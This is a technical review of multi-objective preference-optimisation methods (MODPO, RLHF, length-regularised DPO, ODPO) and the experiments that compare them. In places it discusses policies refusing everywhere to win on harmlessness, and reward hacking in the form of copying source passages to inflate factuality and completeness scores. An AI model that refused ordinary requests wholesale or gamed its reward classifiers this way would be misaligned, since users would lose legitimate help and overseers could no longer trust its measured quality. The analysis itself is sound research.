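Another weakness of the harmlessness model comes from training on comparisons. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that a model trained this way has to score one of two answers as more harmful, even when both are harmless. The BeaverTails team reduced this problem by also training the model to give safe and unsafe answers scores of opposite sign, and it gave the correct sign to 96% of test answers. But the model still scores some safe answers as more harmful than others, so a policy could raise its average harmlessness score by changing answers that were already safe.

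The synthetic labels also depart from the Bradley–Terry model because they contain no noise. The answer with the higher reward always wins, whether it leads by 0.1 or by 10. How consistently an answer wins therefore no longer indicates the size of its lead, and in both MODPO and RLHF the scale of the learned rewards depends on how the network generalises and when training stops. As a result, a nominal weight of 0.4 may correspond to a different weight on the true rewards. This mismatch matters less when comparing whole fronts, because a wrong weight mainly moves a model along its front. But it means that the experiment does not test whether MODPO finds the exact policy that is optimal for a given weight vector.

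### Results with synthetic labels

MODPO's front was at least as good as multi-objective RLHF's at both values of β. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness, and RLHF did slightly better on harmlessness.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that RLHF did well on harmlessness because a model can achieve it by refusing to reply. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only the texts that the policy samples. Refusals are easy to find and look much alike, so a policy that samples a few can soon learn to refuse everywhere. A good answer to a difficult prompt is harder to sample by chance. This is a plausible hypothesis, and one way to test it would be to count refusals along the two fronts.

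In theory, the two methods have the same optimal policies, so the gap between them must come from limited data, the network or the training procedure. The training procedure is a likely cause because Zhou and colleagues used the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs for all methods, and they describe reinforcement learning as unstable. RLHF might have done better with settings tuned for it.

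The experiment also measured each policy's KL divergence from the reference model, because a small gain in reward with a much larger divergence can be a sign of over-optimisation. At β = 0.1, where the penalty is weak, MODPO and RLHF had similar divergences, so MODPO did not get its results by moving further from the reference model. At β = 0.5, MODPO's lead was larger, but its divergence was also somewhat higher than RLHF's. Some of that larger lead may therefore come from the extra movement, which makes β = 0.1 the fairer comparison.

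MODPO beat weighted-loss DPO and DPO soups at both values of β. Zhou and colleagues think that weighted-loss DPO does worse because it learns two objectives at once from two noisy datasets, while MODPO learns harmlessness first and then treats it as a fixed function. Weighted-loss DPO may also do worse because it averages probabilities. With noiseless labels, if one answer is more helpful and the other is safer, the combined loss on that pair depends only on $w$, not on how large the differences in helpfulness and safety are.

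The comparison with best-of-n is less clear. Choosing the best of $n$ samples produces a KL divergence of about $\log n - (n-1)/n$, and Zhou and colleagues used this formula to match best-of-n to MODPO's average divergence. For β = 0.5 it gave n = 64, a divergence of 3.2. For β = 0.1 it gave an impractically large number, because $n$ grows exponentially with the divergence. A divergence of 10 would require about 60,000 samples per prompt. They used 128 instead, the most that was feasible for them, so best-of-n had a smaller divergence than MODPO at β = 0.1. They describe MODPO's front as one of the most competitive but don't rank it above best-of-n.

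The plotted fronts somewhat overstate every method's performance. Zhou and colleagues tested each policy every 0.1 epochs, which allows up to 30 checkpoints per weighting over three epochs, and left out the results that were not on any front. Among that many checkpoints, some score well partly by luck, and they would probably score lower on a fresh set of prompts. This selection helps most when a method's scores fluctuate a lot, so it may have favoured RLHF over MODPO. The training runs varied the weights, so they don't show how much a front would move if the training were repeated with the same weights. Readers can check this with the script that Zhou and colleagues released to reproduce the safety experiment.

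### Results with human labels

In the second setting, the policies learned from the original human labels. Nobody knows the rewards behind these labels, so Zhou and colleagues used two language models as judges. Each judge received an answer from the trained policy and one from the original Alpaca model, and scored both from 1 to 10. GPT-4 judged harmlessness. Rating the helpfulness of answers to red-team prompts violated GPT-4's content policy, so text-davinci-003, an older model from the GPT-3.5 series, judged helpfulness.

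This setting is closer to practice because the labels contain human noise and the judges were not used in training. Zhou and colleagues tested only MODPO and multi-objective RLHF here, at β = 0.1. MODPO's front of win rates was marginally better than that of multi-objective RLHF, and its shape was similar to the one in the synthetic experiment. The evidence that MODPO outperforms weighted-loss DPO and DPO soups therefore comes only from synthetic labels.

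Automatic judges can probably detect large differences of this kind. *Safe RLHF* (2023), a related project that also started from Alpaca-7B, had both GPT-4 and human evaluators compare models before and after safety training, and reported the results as Elo ratings, which summarise wins and losses in pairwise comparisons. The gain in helpfulness was 245 points from GPT-4's judgments and 364 from the humans'. For harmlessness, the gains were 268 and 238. Both sets of judgments showed that the model had improved, but they differed by up to half on the size of the gain. A marginal difference between MODPO and RLHF is too small to rely on with judges of this accuracy, and the check did not cover text-davinci-003.

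The helpfulness judge may also have rewarded safety. It was instructed to ignore harm, but in a sample judgment about a student who wanted to beat up a rival for class president, its explanation cited the better answer's warning about the consequences.

Alpaca is also easy to beat on harmlessness, since human labellers in *Safe RLHF* judged 53% of its answers to the evaluation prompts harmful. A high win rate against it shows that training changed the model in the intended direction, but the trained model could still be unsafe.

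### How the answers change with the weight

The samples Zhou and colleagues published show a clear effect of the weights. When a user asked for the Secretary of State's home address, the model with all the weight on helpfulness gave a name and a supposed private address. With a weight of 0.4 on helpfulness, the model gave a public office address, and with 0.1 it declined.

The intermediate models were not always a sensible compromise between helpfulness and harmlessness. When asked how to sell drugs, the model with a weight of 0.4 on helpfulness first declined because selling drugs is illegal, then gave advice on doing it successfully. Zhou and colleagues rated this answer harmful, even though harmlessness had the larger weight in this model.

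Such answers result partly from the data. Every prompt is a red-team prompt, and helpfulness includes helping with harmful requests, so the front largely measures how far a model complies with them. A developer would usually want a model that refuses harmful requests and answers ordinary questions well, but the experiment includes no ordinary questions, so it can't show how well a model answers them.

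A fixed weighting may also be poorly suited to safety. *Safe RLHF* instead sets a limit on average harmfulness. During reinforcement learning, it raises the weight on harmlessness when the model exceeds the limit and lowers it when the model is safe enough. *Safe RLHF* compared this method with seven fixed weights, using GPT-4 as judge. Very high and very low weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights also did worse than the adjustable one. Zhou and colleagues did not use this method as a baseline. The comparison did not include MODPO, but MODPO optimises the same kind of fixed weighted sum.

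### Changing the source of the margin

MODPO requires two choices that the theory leaves open. Either objective can supply the labels while the other supplies the margin, and the margin reward can take different forms. Zhou and colleagues compared three variants in the synthetic setting:

- harmlessness as the margin, with the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model, as in the main experiment
- helpfulness as the margin, again with an implicit reward
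- harmlessness as the margin, with an explicit reward model, which adds a linear layer to Alpaca to produce a score

None of the three fronts dominated the others. The derivation predicts this for the choice of which objective to label, because the optimal policy depends on the weighted sum and not on which of its terms comes from labels. A developer can therefore label whichever objective is more convenient. Swapping the labeled objective only moves the point where the loss is undefined from zero weight on helpfulness to zero weight on harmlessness.

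The similar results for implicit and explicit rewards are a little more surprising, because Shi and colleagues found an advantage for explicit reward models on safety data with a similar number of training pairs. Noiseless labels may have made the preferences easier to learn, or the difference may have been too small to see in a front. The ablation does not show whether the two forms would also perform similarly with noisy human labels.

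### Training cost

MODPO's clearest advantage over RLHF was that it needed less compute. Zhou and colleagues measured 4.0 GPU hours per model with MODPO, compared with 13.8 with multi-objective RLHF. On their eight A100 GPUs, this is about half an hour compared with an hour and three quarters.

MODPO needs about 24 GPU hours for all six weightings, less than a third of RLHF's total. These figures exclude the time to train separate reward models, of which RLHF needs two and MODPO needs none.

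DPO soups take even less compute. Two DPO runs of about four hours each take roughly 8 GPU hours, and the developer can then average the two models for any number of weightings with almost no further compute. MODPO needs another four hours for each new weighting, but it showed a better front with synthetic labels. Best-of-n needs no policy training, but the developer has to generate 64 or 128 answers every time a user asks a question.

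## Rule-based rewards: the long-form question answering experiment

In the BeaverTails experiment, the harmlessness reward, like the labels, came from preference pairs. But an auxiliary reward can be any function that scores a response, including an error classifier that scores one answer at a time. Zhou and colleagues tried this in a second experiment, where language models answer factual questions from Wikipedia passages. Public reward models for specific kinds of error supply the margins.

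### Marking errors in QA-Feedback

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the dataset, QA-Feedback, which is built from ambiguous questions. One example is who plays Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*, where the answer depends on whether the user means the film or the television series. Each prompt contains the question and several passages, and reference answers are about 65 words long. The dataset has 3,853 questions for training, 500 for development and 948 for testing.

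The researchers fine-tuned T5-large, an older and fairly small language model, on 1,000 of the training questions and had it answer the others. Crowdworkers marked every error they found in one answer per question. Separately, the same workers compared pairs of answers on overall quality. They agreed with each other more often about the errors than about the comparisons.

The error annotations became three reward models:

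| Reward | Penalises | Unit scored | Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Sub-sentence, cut at commas and semicolons | +1 or −1 | 70% |
| Factuality | Claims that are wrong or that the passages do not support | Sentence | +1 or −1 | 78% |
| Completeness | Missing information | Whole answer | Continuous | 71% |

Zhou and colleagues describe the factuality reward as scoring sub-sentences too, but the original model scores whole sentences. Wu and colleagues trained the completeness reward on pairs of answers in which one was missing less information, so it is not really a rule. A reward model they trained on the overall preferences picked the better answer only 57% of the time, which suggests the preference labels in this dataset are hard to learn from.

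MODPO requires one score per answer, and the sum of the segment scores matches what reinforcement learning maximises. Suppose one answer has five relevant sub-sentences and one irrelevant one, so it scores 4, and another has three of each, so it scores 0. If annotators prefer the second answer and relevance has a weight of 0.6, the margin is $0.6 \times (0 - 4) = -2.4$. The score's units are arbitrary, so how much relevance counts depends on them as well as on the weight.

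### Design and results

Zhou and colleagues ran three experiments, each combining overall preference with one of the three rewards. The preference pairs supplied the labels, weighted by $w$ (0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1), and the other reward supplied the margin, weighted by $1-w$. The policy was LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on example answers, and β was 0.5. The three reward models were already public, so MODPO's first stage was unnecessary. For multi-objective RLHF, the researchers still had to train a preference reward model, since no public one existed for this dataset.

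MODPO had the better Pareto front in all three experiments, at a similar KL divergence from the reference model. Its lead was larger for relevance and factuality than for completeness. Moving weight from overall preference to a specific reward lowered the preference score only slightly.

They attribute this to the relevance and factuality rewards being discrete. In reinforcement learning, a small change in a sampled answer can flip a classifier's label for one segment and change the total reward by 2. This makes the gradient noisy, especially next to a preference reward that changes smoothly. MODPO avoids this noise because it never estimates a gradient from sampled rewards. The smaller gap for completeness, which has a continuous score, is consistent with this explanation. But some gap remained there, so discreteness can't be the whole reason, and the three rewards also differ in other ways.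 A direct test would replace the +1 and −1 with the classifier's probabilities to see whether RLHF then matches MODPO.

The result is a little surprising given the data's coverage. The stored answers were generated by T5-large, not the model being trained, whereas in the safety experiment Alpaca had generated them itself. RLHF trained on LLaMA's own samples and still did worse.

MODPO took 9.4 GPU hours per model and RLHF took 34.0. Both figures are more than double those of the safety experiment, where prompts had at most 128 tokens. Prompts in this experiment include the passages and can have up to 1,024 tokens. Training a front of four weightings therefore takes about 38 GPU hours with MODPO and 136 with RLHF.

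### The same models supplied the margins and the scores

The true rewards for this task are unknown, and Zhou and colleagues wanted to avoid the expense of GPT judges, so they scored the trained policies with the reward models that had supplied the margins and with the preference model from RLHF. They left best-of-n out of the main comparison because it selected from 12 answers using the same models that then scored its selection. It scored far above both other methods.

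This overlap does not explain why MODPO outperformed RLHF. If anything, it favours RLHF, which maximised both scores directly, while MODPO learned overall preference only from the labels. RLHF still scored lower on the objective it was trained to maximise, which suggests that it was hard to train.

It is harder to tell whether the answers improved. The two classifiers misclassify between a fifth and a third of segments, and a policy can raise its score by writing text that they misclassify. Wu and colleagues chose not to grade ChatGPT's answers with these classifiers, which were trained on T5-large's answers and might not generalise to ChatGPT's. They might not generalise to LLaMA's answers either.

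Human evaluations provide some evidence that the rewards are useful. When Wu and colleagues trained T5-large by reinforcement learning on all three rewards together, evaluators found fewer factual errors than before this training. They judged the new answers more complete in 23% of comparisons and less complete in 11.5%. These results support the three rewards in combination, on the model whose answers were used to train them.

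One of the published samples shows how weak the connection can be. A user asks how many Indian states are under Congress. According to the passages, the Congress-led alliance is in power in three. The model with all its weight on preference produced the answer 28. With a weight of 0.9 on factuality, it produced 29 states and 7 union territories, the total for the whole country according to the passages. Both answers are wrong, although Zhou and colleagues present the change as a reduction in hallucination.

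Other samples are more convincing. On the question about Patrick, the model with all its weight on preference summarised the film's plot, while the model with most of its weight on relevance named both actors.

### Copying the passages

At $w = 0.1$, models trained for factuality or completeness sometimes copied the passages. Asked when Toronto hosted baseball's All-Star Game, the factuality model reproduced almost the entire Wikipedia passage, including the winning and losing pitchers. The model at $w = 1$ also copied but stopped after three sentences.

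These rewards favor copying because the passages nearly always support a copied sentence, and each supported sentence adds +1. Wu and colleagues also found that the factuality classifier's mistakes are often on sentences that heavily rephrase a passage, so a correct paraphrase is more likely to be penalized than a copied sentence.

The same behaviour had appeared earlier in reinforcement learning. Removing the relevance reward while keeping the other two increased the average answer length from 102 to 179 tokens, and the model copied a lot of text. Completeness rose from 0.27 to 0.74, but the share of sub-sentences that the classifier labelled relevant fell from 52% to 25%. The factuality and completeness experiments with MODPO have no relevance reward, so only the small weight on overall preference discourages copying. The copying isn't visible in the fronts because copied text scores well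 on the auxiliary reward and the preference score hardly fell.

### A binary label as the margin

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan et al., 2026) uses an even simpler factuality reward. GPT-4o-mini labels each response in a preference dataset as factual or hallucinated. The method first swaps the two responses if only the winner is hallucinated. The loss then subtracts a fixed margin when the winner is factual and the loser is hallucinated.

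On Qwen3-8B, training with both the margin and the swap cut the share of answers with noticeable factual errors from 42% to 8%, compared with 30% for plain DPO. The margin alone reached 15% and the swap alone 28%, so most of the improvement on this model came from the margin. The margin did not help Gemma-2-9B, which did slightly better with the swap alone, and Gemma-2-2B made more errors after training (11.6%) than before (9.8%).

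GPT-4o-mini also judged these results, so the labels and the scores again come from the same source. But Chaduvula and colleagues made two checks that the QA-Feedback experiment lacks. First, the judge's scores correlated at 0.8 with human annotations on a sample of answers. Second, they tested Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions with fixed correct answers. On questions with a single correct choice, their method raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 58.5%, while plain DPO lowered it to 47%.

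### Three objectives

Zhou and colleagues also combined three objectives, with weights in steps of one third, which gives ten weight vectors. The first combination was relevance, factuality and completeness. Since copying improves both factuality and completeness, they worried that this combination effectively had only two objectives, so in a second one they replaced completeness with overall preference. MODPO's front dominated that of RLHF in both cases. The same reward models again scored the outputs, so these results extend the earlier finding to more objectives but don't make it more reliable.

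In the first combination, all three rewards come from models, so there is no labelled objective. The MODPO loss needs labels, so the experiment replaces the preference labels with random ones. The second combination is ordinary MODPO with two rewards in the margin.

### Training on coin flips

Random labels can still train the model because the loss models the labels using the implicit reward difference minus the margin. If the labels contain no information, the implicit reward difference must equal the margin.

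Take two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt, and let a coin flip decide which one to call the winner. Each wins half the time, so under the Bradley–Terry model their labelled rewards are equal and $\Delta r_k = 0$. Put all the real objectives into one auxiliary reward $r$, already weighted, and set the labelled objective's weight to 1 so that nothing needs rescaling. Let $d$ be the logit when $y_1$ is the winner:

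$$d = \Delta\hat r_\theta - \big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

If $y_2$ is the winner instead, the implicit reward difference and the margin both change sign, so the logit is $-d$. The average loss over the two outcomes is

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-d) = \tfrac12\log\big(2 + e^{d} + e^{-d}\big)$$

This is lowest at $d = 0$, where the implicit reward difference equals the margin. If that holds for every pair of responses, the policy is the optimal policy for $r$.

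Suppose A scores 3 lower than B on harmlessness, harmlessness is the only objective, β = 1, and the reference model gives each answer half the time. Before training, $d$ is 3 when A wins and −3 when B wins, so the gradient weights are 0.05 and 0.95, as in the worked example for MODPO. The policy moves towards B even though each answer wins equally often. It stops when A's implicit reward is 3 lower than B's, at which point it gives A 5% of the time.

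This argument assumes many coin flips per pair. If the developer flips once and stores the result, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the policy moves towards the arbitrary winner. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves that the plain DPO loss is lowest when the loser's probability is zero, in a simple setting where no response appears in more than one pair and the policy can set each probability freely. A larger β slows the approach to this solution but does not change it. A margin does not prevent it either, since it only shifts the logit by a finite amount.

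As with ordinary DPO labels, opposite flips on similar pairs limit this effect. A simple remedy is to redraw the random flip at every step or to include each pair in both orders. Including both orders gives the average loss exactly and removes the noise from single flips, which give every pair a gradient weight of 0.5 in a random direction even when the policy is already optimal.

### Regressing on reward differences

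Once both orders are in the loss, no labels remain, and training amounts to fitting the implicit reward difference to a known number. The obvious way to do that is least squares:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\Delta\hat r_\theta - (r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))\big)^2\Big]$$

Two groups proposed this loss in 2024. Fisch and colleagues apply it to stored pairs and call it reward distillation, because the policy learns to reproduce an explicit reward model. They prove, without assuming the Bradley–Terry model, that it leads to the RLHF optimum if the pairs cover all possible responses.

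*REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same loss on new samples. In each round, the current policy generates two answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the policy is fitted to the difference in scores. The current policy also replaces the reference model, so the penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round rather than its total distance from the original model.

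The squared loss and the coin-flip loss have the same minimum if the policy can match every reward difference, but they weight errors differently. Under the squared loss, a pair that is off by 10 has ten times the gradient of a pair that is off by 1. Under the coin-flip loss, the gradient with respect to the error $d$ is $\sigma(d) - \tfrac12$, which never exceeds one half, so the first pair's gradient is only about twice the second's. When the policy can't fit all the pairs, a few extreme rewards can therefore dominate the squared loss, while their influence on the coin-flip loss is limited. This matters most if the extreme rewards are mistakes.

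It is unclear how much a policy gains from training on the size of the reward difference. Gao and colleagues compared REBEL with a version of DPO that also samples new pairs but trains only on which answer scored higher. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred REBEL's summaries to human ones 70% of the time, compared with 63% for the DPO version and 67% for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. The evidence is weaker for stored pairs. When Fisch and colleagues compared distillation with plain DPO on a helpfulness dataset, each won 48.2% of the comparisons.

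*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the squared loss with a logistic loss that turns the reward difference into a preference probability and uses it as a soft label. After training on stored pairs, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave answers that beat the starting model's 69% of the time with the logistic loss and 63% with the squared loss. For the 70-billion-parameter model, trained only once per method, the figures were 79% and 72%. Plain DPO did about as well as the logistic loss for both models, so the size of the reward difference added little on these data.

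Their soft-label loss is related to the coin-flip loss but not identical to it. Reward differences of 8 and 10 both correspond to a preference probability of almost 100%, so the soft-label loss hardly distinguishes them. The coin-flip loss subtracts the target reward difference before applying the logistic function, so it still pulls a policy with a difference of 8 towards a target of 10, at about three quarters of its maximum strength.

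## Length and strength of preference as margins

The classifiers behind the question-answering margins make many mistakes, so when a model trained with those margins performs badly, it is hard to tell whether the margin or the reward is the cause. Two other methods have margins that are easier to understand. Length-regularised DPO takes its margin from each response's token count, which is exact. DPO with an offset (ODPO) takes its margin from a score for the same objective as the labels. Both losses look almost the same as MODPO's, but the length margin changes which answers the policy favours, while the offset, under the usual assumptions, only changes how strongly it favours them.

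### A cost for every token

In human preference data, preferred answers tend to be slightly longer than rejected ones. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, counted an average of 79.6 tokens in preferred answers and 75.7 in rejected ones in HH, a public dataset of conversations with an assistant. In TL;DR, a dataset of short summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. DPO amplifies this difference, and models trained on these pairs wrote answers about twice as long on average as those in the data.

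Their remedy charges the policy α for every token. With $|y|$ for the number of tokens in a response, the objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The optimal policy is the reference model reweighted by $\exp\big((r - \alpha|y|)/\beta\big)$. As in the derivation of MODPO, we solve this for the reward behind the labels:

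$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \alpha|y| + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term cancels within a pair, which leaves the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\Delta\hat r_\theta + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big)\Big]$$

This is MODPO with $-|y|$ as the auxiliary reward, except that the weights, 1 and α, don't sum to one. Dividing both weights and β by $1+\alpha$ gives MODPO's loss exactly, with $w_k = 1/(1+\alpha)$. For α = 0.01, the labelled objective has a weight of 99% and brevity 1%.

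A weight of 1% can have a large effect, depending on the units. With α = 0.01, 100 extra tokens reduce the reward by one unit, so an answer that is 100 tokens longer must win 73% of comparisons to offset the penalty. If β = 0.1, the penalty lowers the longer answer's optimal log-odds by $0.01 \times 100 / 0.1 = 10$ nats (units of natural logarithm). When plain DPO would make the two answers equally likely, the regularised optimum gives the longer one about once in 22,000 times.

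The penalty may serve brevity as a second objective that the developer values for its own sake, or it may correct a bias toward length in the labels. In the second case, suppose the annotators' reward is true quality plus $b$ for every token. Setting α = $b$ then cancels the bias, and the optimal policy is the one for quality alone. But $b$ is unknown and probably varies, since extra length may help in an answer about tax law but not in a greeting.

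### Plus or minus

The plus sign on the length difference in this loss is consistent with MODPO, which subtracts its margin. The auxiliary reward is the negative token count, so the margin is $-\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$, and subtracting it adds $\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$.

Some printed versions of the loss have the opposite sign. Xiao and colleagues print a minus in their table of DPO variants, although they describe the term as a length penalty. At least one version of the paper by Park and colleagues also has the minus. The objective and the optimal policy in that version are correct, but in the next line, which solves for $r$, the term $\alpha|y|$ keeps its minus sign when it moves to the other side of the equation.

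To see what the reversed sign would train, we can repeat the usual argument. With enough labels, the logit settles at $\Delta r$, the difference in the labelled reward, so

$$\Delta\hat r_\theta - \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big) = \Delta r \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Delta\hat r_\theta = \Delta r + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)$$

This is the optimum for $r + \alpha|y|$, which rewards the policy for every token. In the example above, the longer answer would gain 10 nats instead of losing 10, so the mistake moves the log-odds by 20 nats.

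At the first training step, DPO gives every pair a gradient weight of 0.5. With the plus sign and α = 0.01, a pair whose winner is 100 tokens shorter than the loser gets 0.73 instead, and a pair whose winner is 100 tokens longer gets 0.27. The minus sign swaps these two weights.

Park and colleagues describe their loss as giving more weight to pairs in which the chosen answer is shorter, which is true only with the plus sign. Their regularised models also wrote shorter answers. The mistake is therefore very probably in the printed formula, not the experimental code. But a developer who copied the formula from the survey would train a model to write longer answers.

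### Length-regularised models in practice

Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, on both datasets, setting β to 0.05, 0.1 or 0.5 and trying several values of α. They sampled 256 answers from each model and used GPT-4 to compare them with the preferred answers in the dataset.

At a given β, the penalty made the answers considerably shorter. Win rates rose slightly on HH and fell slightly on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. The penalty therefore removed much of the extra length without measurably changing quality. This result is more encouraging because GPT-4, which judged the answers, tends to favour longer ones, and that bias should have lowered the win rates of the shorter answers.

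The paper's large reported gains come from comparing models with the same average answer length. Without a length penalty, a developer can keep answers short by raising β to 0.5, which holds the policy close to the reference model. Length-regularised models with a smaller β matched the β = 0.5 models in answer length and had significantly higher win rates, by close to 20% on HH and 15% on TL;DR. They also moved significantly further from the reference model. The penalty helped here because it let the policy learn more from the preferences without becoming verbose.

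A run over two epochs on HH supports this explanation. Plain DPO reached its highest win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the starting model's. After that, only the length and the KL divergence kept growing. The regularised model improved steadily and finished with a higher win rate than plain DPO, with answers little more than half as long and less than 40% of the divergence. Park and colleagues suggest that plain DPO first learns length, the easy feature, and then fails to pick up subtler ones.

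Anyone repeating the experiments will have to guess some of the settings. The paper gives the values of α for TL;DR as 0.05 in one place, 0.2 and 0.5 in another, and 0.02 and 0.05 in a third. It also attributes part of the matched-length result to β = 0.01, which is not among the values tested and is probably a typo for 0.1.

Park and colleagues got more modest results with Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, using α = 0.05 and β = 0.1. It scored 6.50 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, compared with 6.48 for plain DPO, and its answers were about 2.5% shorter. By the formula, these settings should lower a response's log-probability by 50 nats for every 100 extra tokens. A policy near the optimum the formula describes would give terse answers, so one epoch of training must have stopped far short of it. The formula reliably predicts the direction of the change in length but predicts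 its size poorly.

In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the method as a baseline on larger models. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 47.9% for Llama 3 8B, compared with 46.8% for DPO, and 24.8% for Mistral 7B, compared with 22.5% for DPO. Their standard errors for the uncorrected win rates are between 1.2 and 1.5 points, so the Llama difference could easily be chance.

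Knowing the reward exactly does not solve the coverage problem. Park and colleagues measured how well an answer's length predicted its implicit reward. The two were almost unrelated on the stored answers, but length explained between 30% and 46% of the variance on answers the trained models generated, and the regularised models showed the same pattern. The loss had corrected for length on the stored pairs, but the policy still extrapolated a bias towards longer answers when the answers were unlike those in the data.

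### Strength of preference as an offset

Some datasets have information on how much better the preferred response is, because annotators graded each response or because a classifier can score them. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, use it to set a margin, which they call an offset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\Delta\hat r_\theta - \Delta_r\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta_r = \alpha\, f\big(\text{score}(x,y_w) - \text{score}(x,y_l)\big)$$

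The function $f$ is increasing, so clearer wins get larger offsets, and α = 0 gives back DPO.

"Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset" justifies the ODPO loss by adding random noise to each implicit reward. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the chance that the winner's noisy reward exceeds the loser's is $\sigma(\Delta\hat r_\theta)$, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The chance that it is higher by at least the offset $\Delta_r$ is $\sigma(\Delta\hat r_\theta - \Delta_r)$. Minimising the ODPO loss therefore maximises the chance that each winner's noisy reward exceeds the loser's by at least the offset.

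The ODPO loss has the same form as the MODPO loss, with $w_k = 1$ and the offset as the margin. In ODPO, the score used to compute the offset measures the same quality as the labels, so both train the policy on the same objective. The offset would add a second objective if the score measured safety and the labels measured helpfulness.

The effect is easiest to see when $f$ leaves the difference unchanged. Suppose that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model for a reward $r$, and the offset is α times the difference in that same reward. When a label goes against the reward, the offset is negative. With enough labels, the logit again settles at $\Delta r$, so

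$$\Delta\hat r_\theta - \alpha\,\Delta r = \Delta r \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Delta\hat r_\theta = (1+\alpha)\,\Delta r$$

The implicit reward difference on the left contains β as a factor, so dividing both sides by $1+\alpha$ gives the condition for the DPO optimum with β replaced by $\beta/(1+\alpha)$. An offset with α = 1 is therefore the same as halving β. If β = 1, answer A's reward is 2 higher than B's, and the reference model produces each answer half the time, then DPO produces A 88% of the time and ODPO with α = 1 produces it 98% of the time. Changing β cannot imitate the length penalty, because the penalty can reverse the order of two answers.

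So with unlimited Bradley–Terry labels, a smaller β would do everything this kind of offset does. With limited data, DPO has to infer the size of each preference from conflicting labels on similar pairs, whereas ODPO is given that size directly.

The offset matters even more when the labels contain no noise, as in MODPO's synthetic experiment, because such labels carry no information about how strongly one text is preferred. Amini and colleagues created most of their training pairs this way, using a classifier to score two texts and labeling the higher-scoring one the winner.

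### Logarithmic offsets

In their main experiments, Amini and colleagues set α = 1 and used the logarithm of the score difference as the offset. This offset no longer has the form of a MODPO margin, because the logarithm of a difference generally can't be written as a difference between two rewards.

A margin that comes from a reward function $g$ equals $g(x,y_w) - g(x,y_l)$, so it changes sign when the two responses are swapped, and the margin between A and C is the sum of the margins between A and B and between B and C. The logarithmic offset has neither property. Swapping the responses would require the logarithm of a negative number, which is undefined, and Amini and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping only pairs in which the winner has the higher score. The offsets also do not add up. If A scores 3, B scores 2 and C scores 1, the offsets between neighbours are log 1 = 0, but the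 offset between A and C is log 2 ≈ 0.69. No reward function produces these three offsets, so the proposition that lets MODPO subtract any fixed function does not apply.

The loss still does something sensible. Writing δ for the score difference, it simplifies to

$$-\log\sigma\big(\Delta\hat r_\theta - \log\delta\big) = \log\big(1 + \delta\, e^{-\Delta\hat r_\theta}\big)$$

For a pair whose scores differ by $\delta$, the gradient weight at the start of training is $\delta/(1+\delta)$, whereas DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. A pair whose scores differ by 0.01 gets a weight of about 0.01, so it has little effect on the update.

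Amini and colleagues describe their method differently, as a requirement that winners lead by a certain amount. When δ is below 1, the logarithm is negative and the requirement is weaker than DPO's. In their sentiment experiment, negative film reviews score between 0 and 0.5 and positive ones between 1.5 and 2. Two reviews of the same sentiment differ by at most 0.5, so the pair's starting weight is at most one third. Two of opposite sentiment differ by between 1 and 2, which gives a starting weight between one half and two thirds. Much of the method's effect there may come from giving less weight to pairs with similar scores.

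Amini and colleagues compared three offsets on 5,000 pairs from this task, and all three did better than DPO. With the logarithm of the score difference, models reached an average reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4, whereas the plain difference needed a divergence of around 1 to reach the same reward. The difference between the logarithms of the two scores, which is a true reward difference because each response contributes its own logarithm, fell in between. The logarithm of the difference did best even though it corresponds to no reward function, which suggests that how a loss weights its pairs can matter more in a small dataset than its theoretical optimum.

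### Where offsets helped

In the sentiment experiment, Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. They ran both methods with 14 values of β and two random seeds, pooled the 28 results from each, and identified which lay on the joint Pareto front of positive sentiment and KL divergence. ODPO produced 100% of the points on the front with 5,000 training pairs, 66% with 7,500, and 100% with 10,000.

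The toxicity experiments used GPT-Neo 2.7B and prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced toxicity, while ODPO cut it almost in half and produced every point on the Pareto front. With 10,000 pairs, DPO nearly matched ODPO, and ODPO's share of the front fell to 57%.

ODPO's lead can't come only from the offset lowering β, because both methods were tested over a wide range of β and would then have traced the same front. The advantage must come from limited data, noiseless labels or the logarithm. The toxicity results suggest limited data, since the gap closed when the dataset grew by a quarter.

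The share of points on a front is a crude measure, since it would be 100% whether one method led by a little or a lot. In the sentiment task, the same classifier made the labels and offsets and scored the results.

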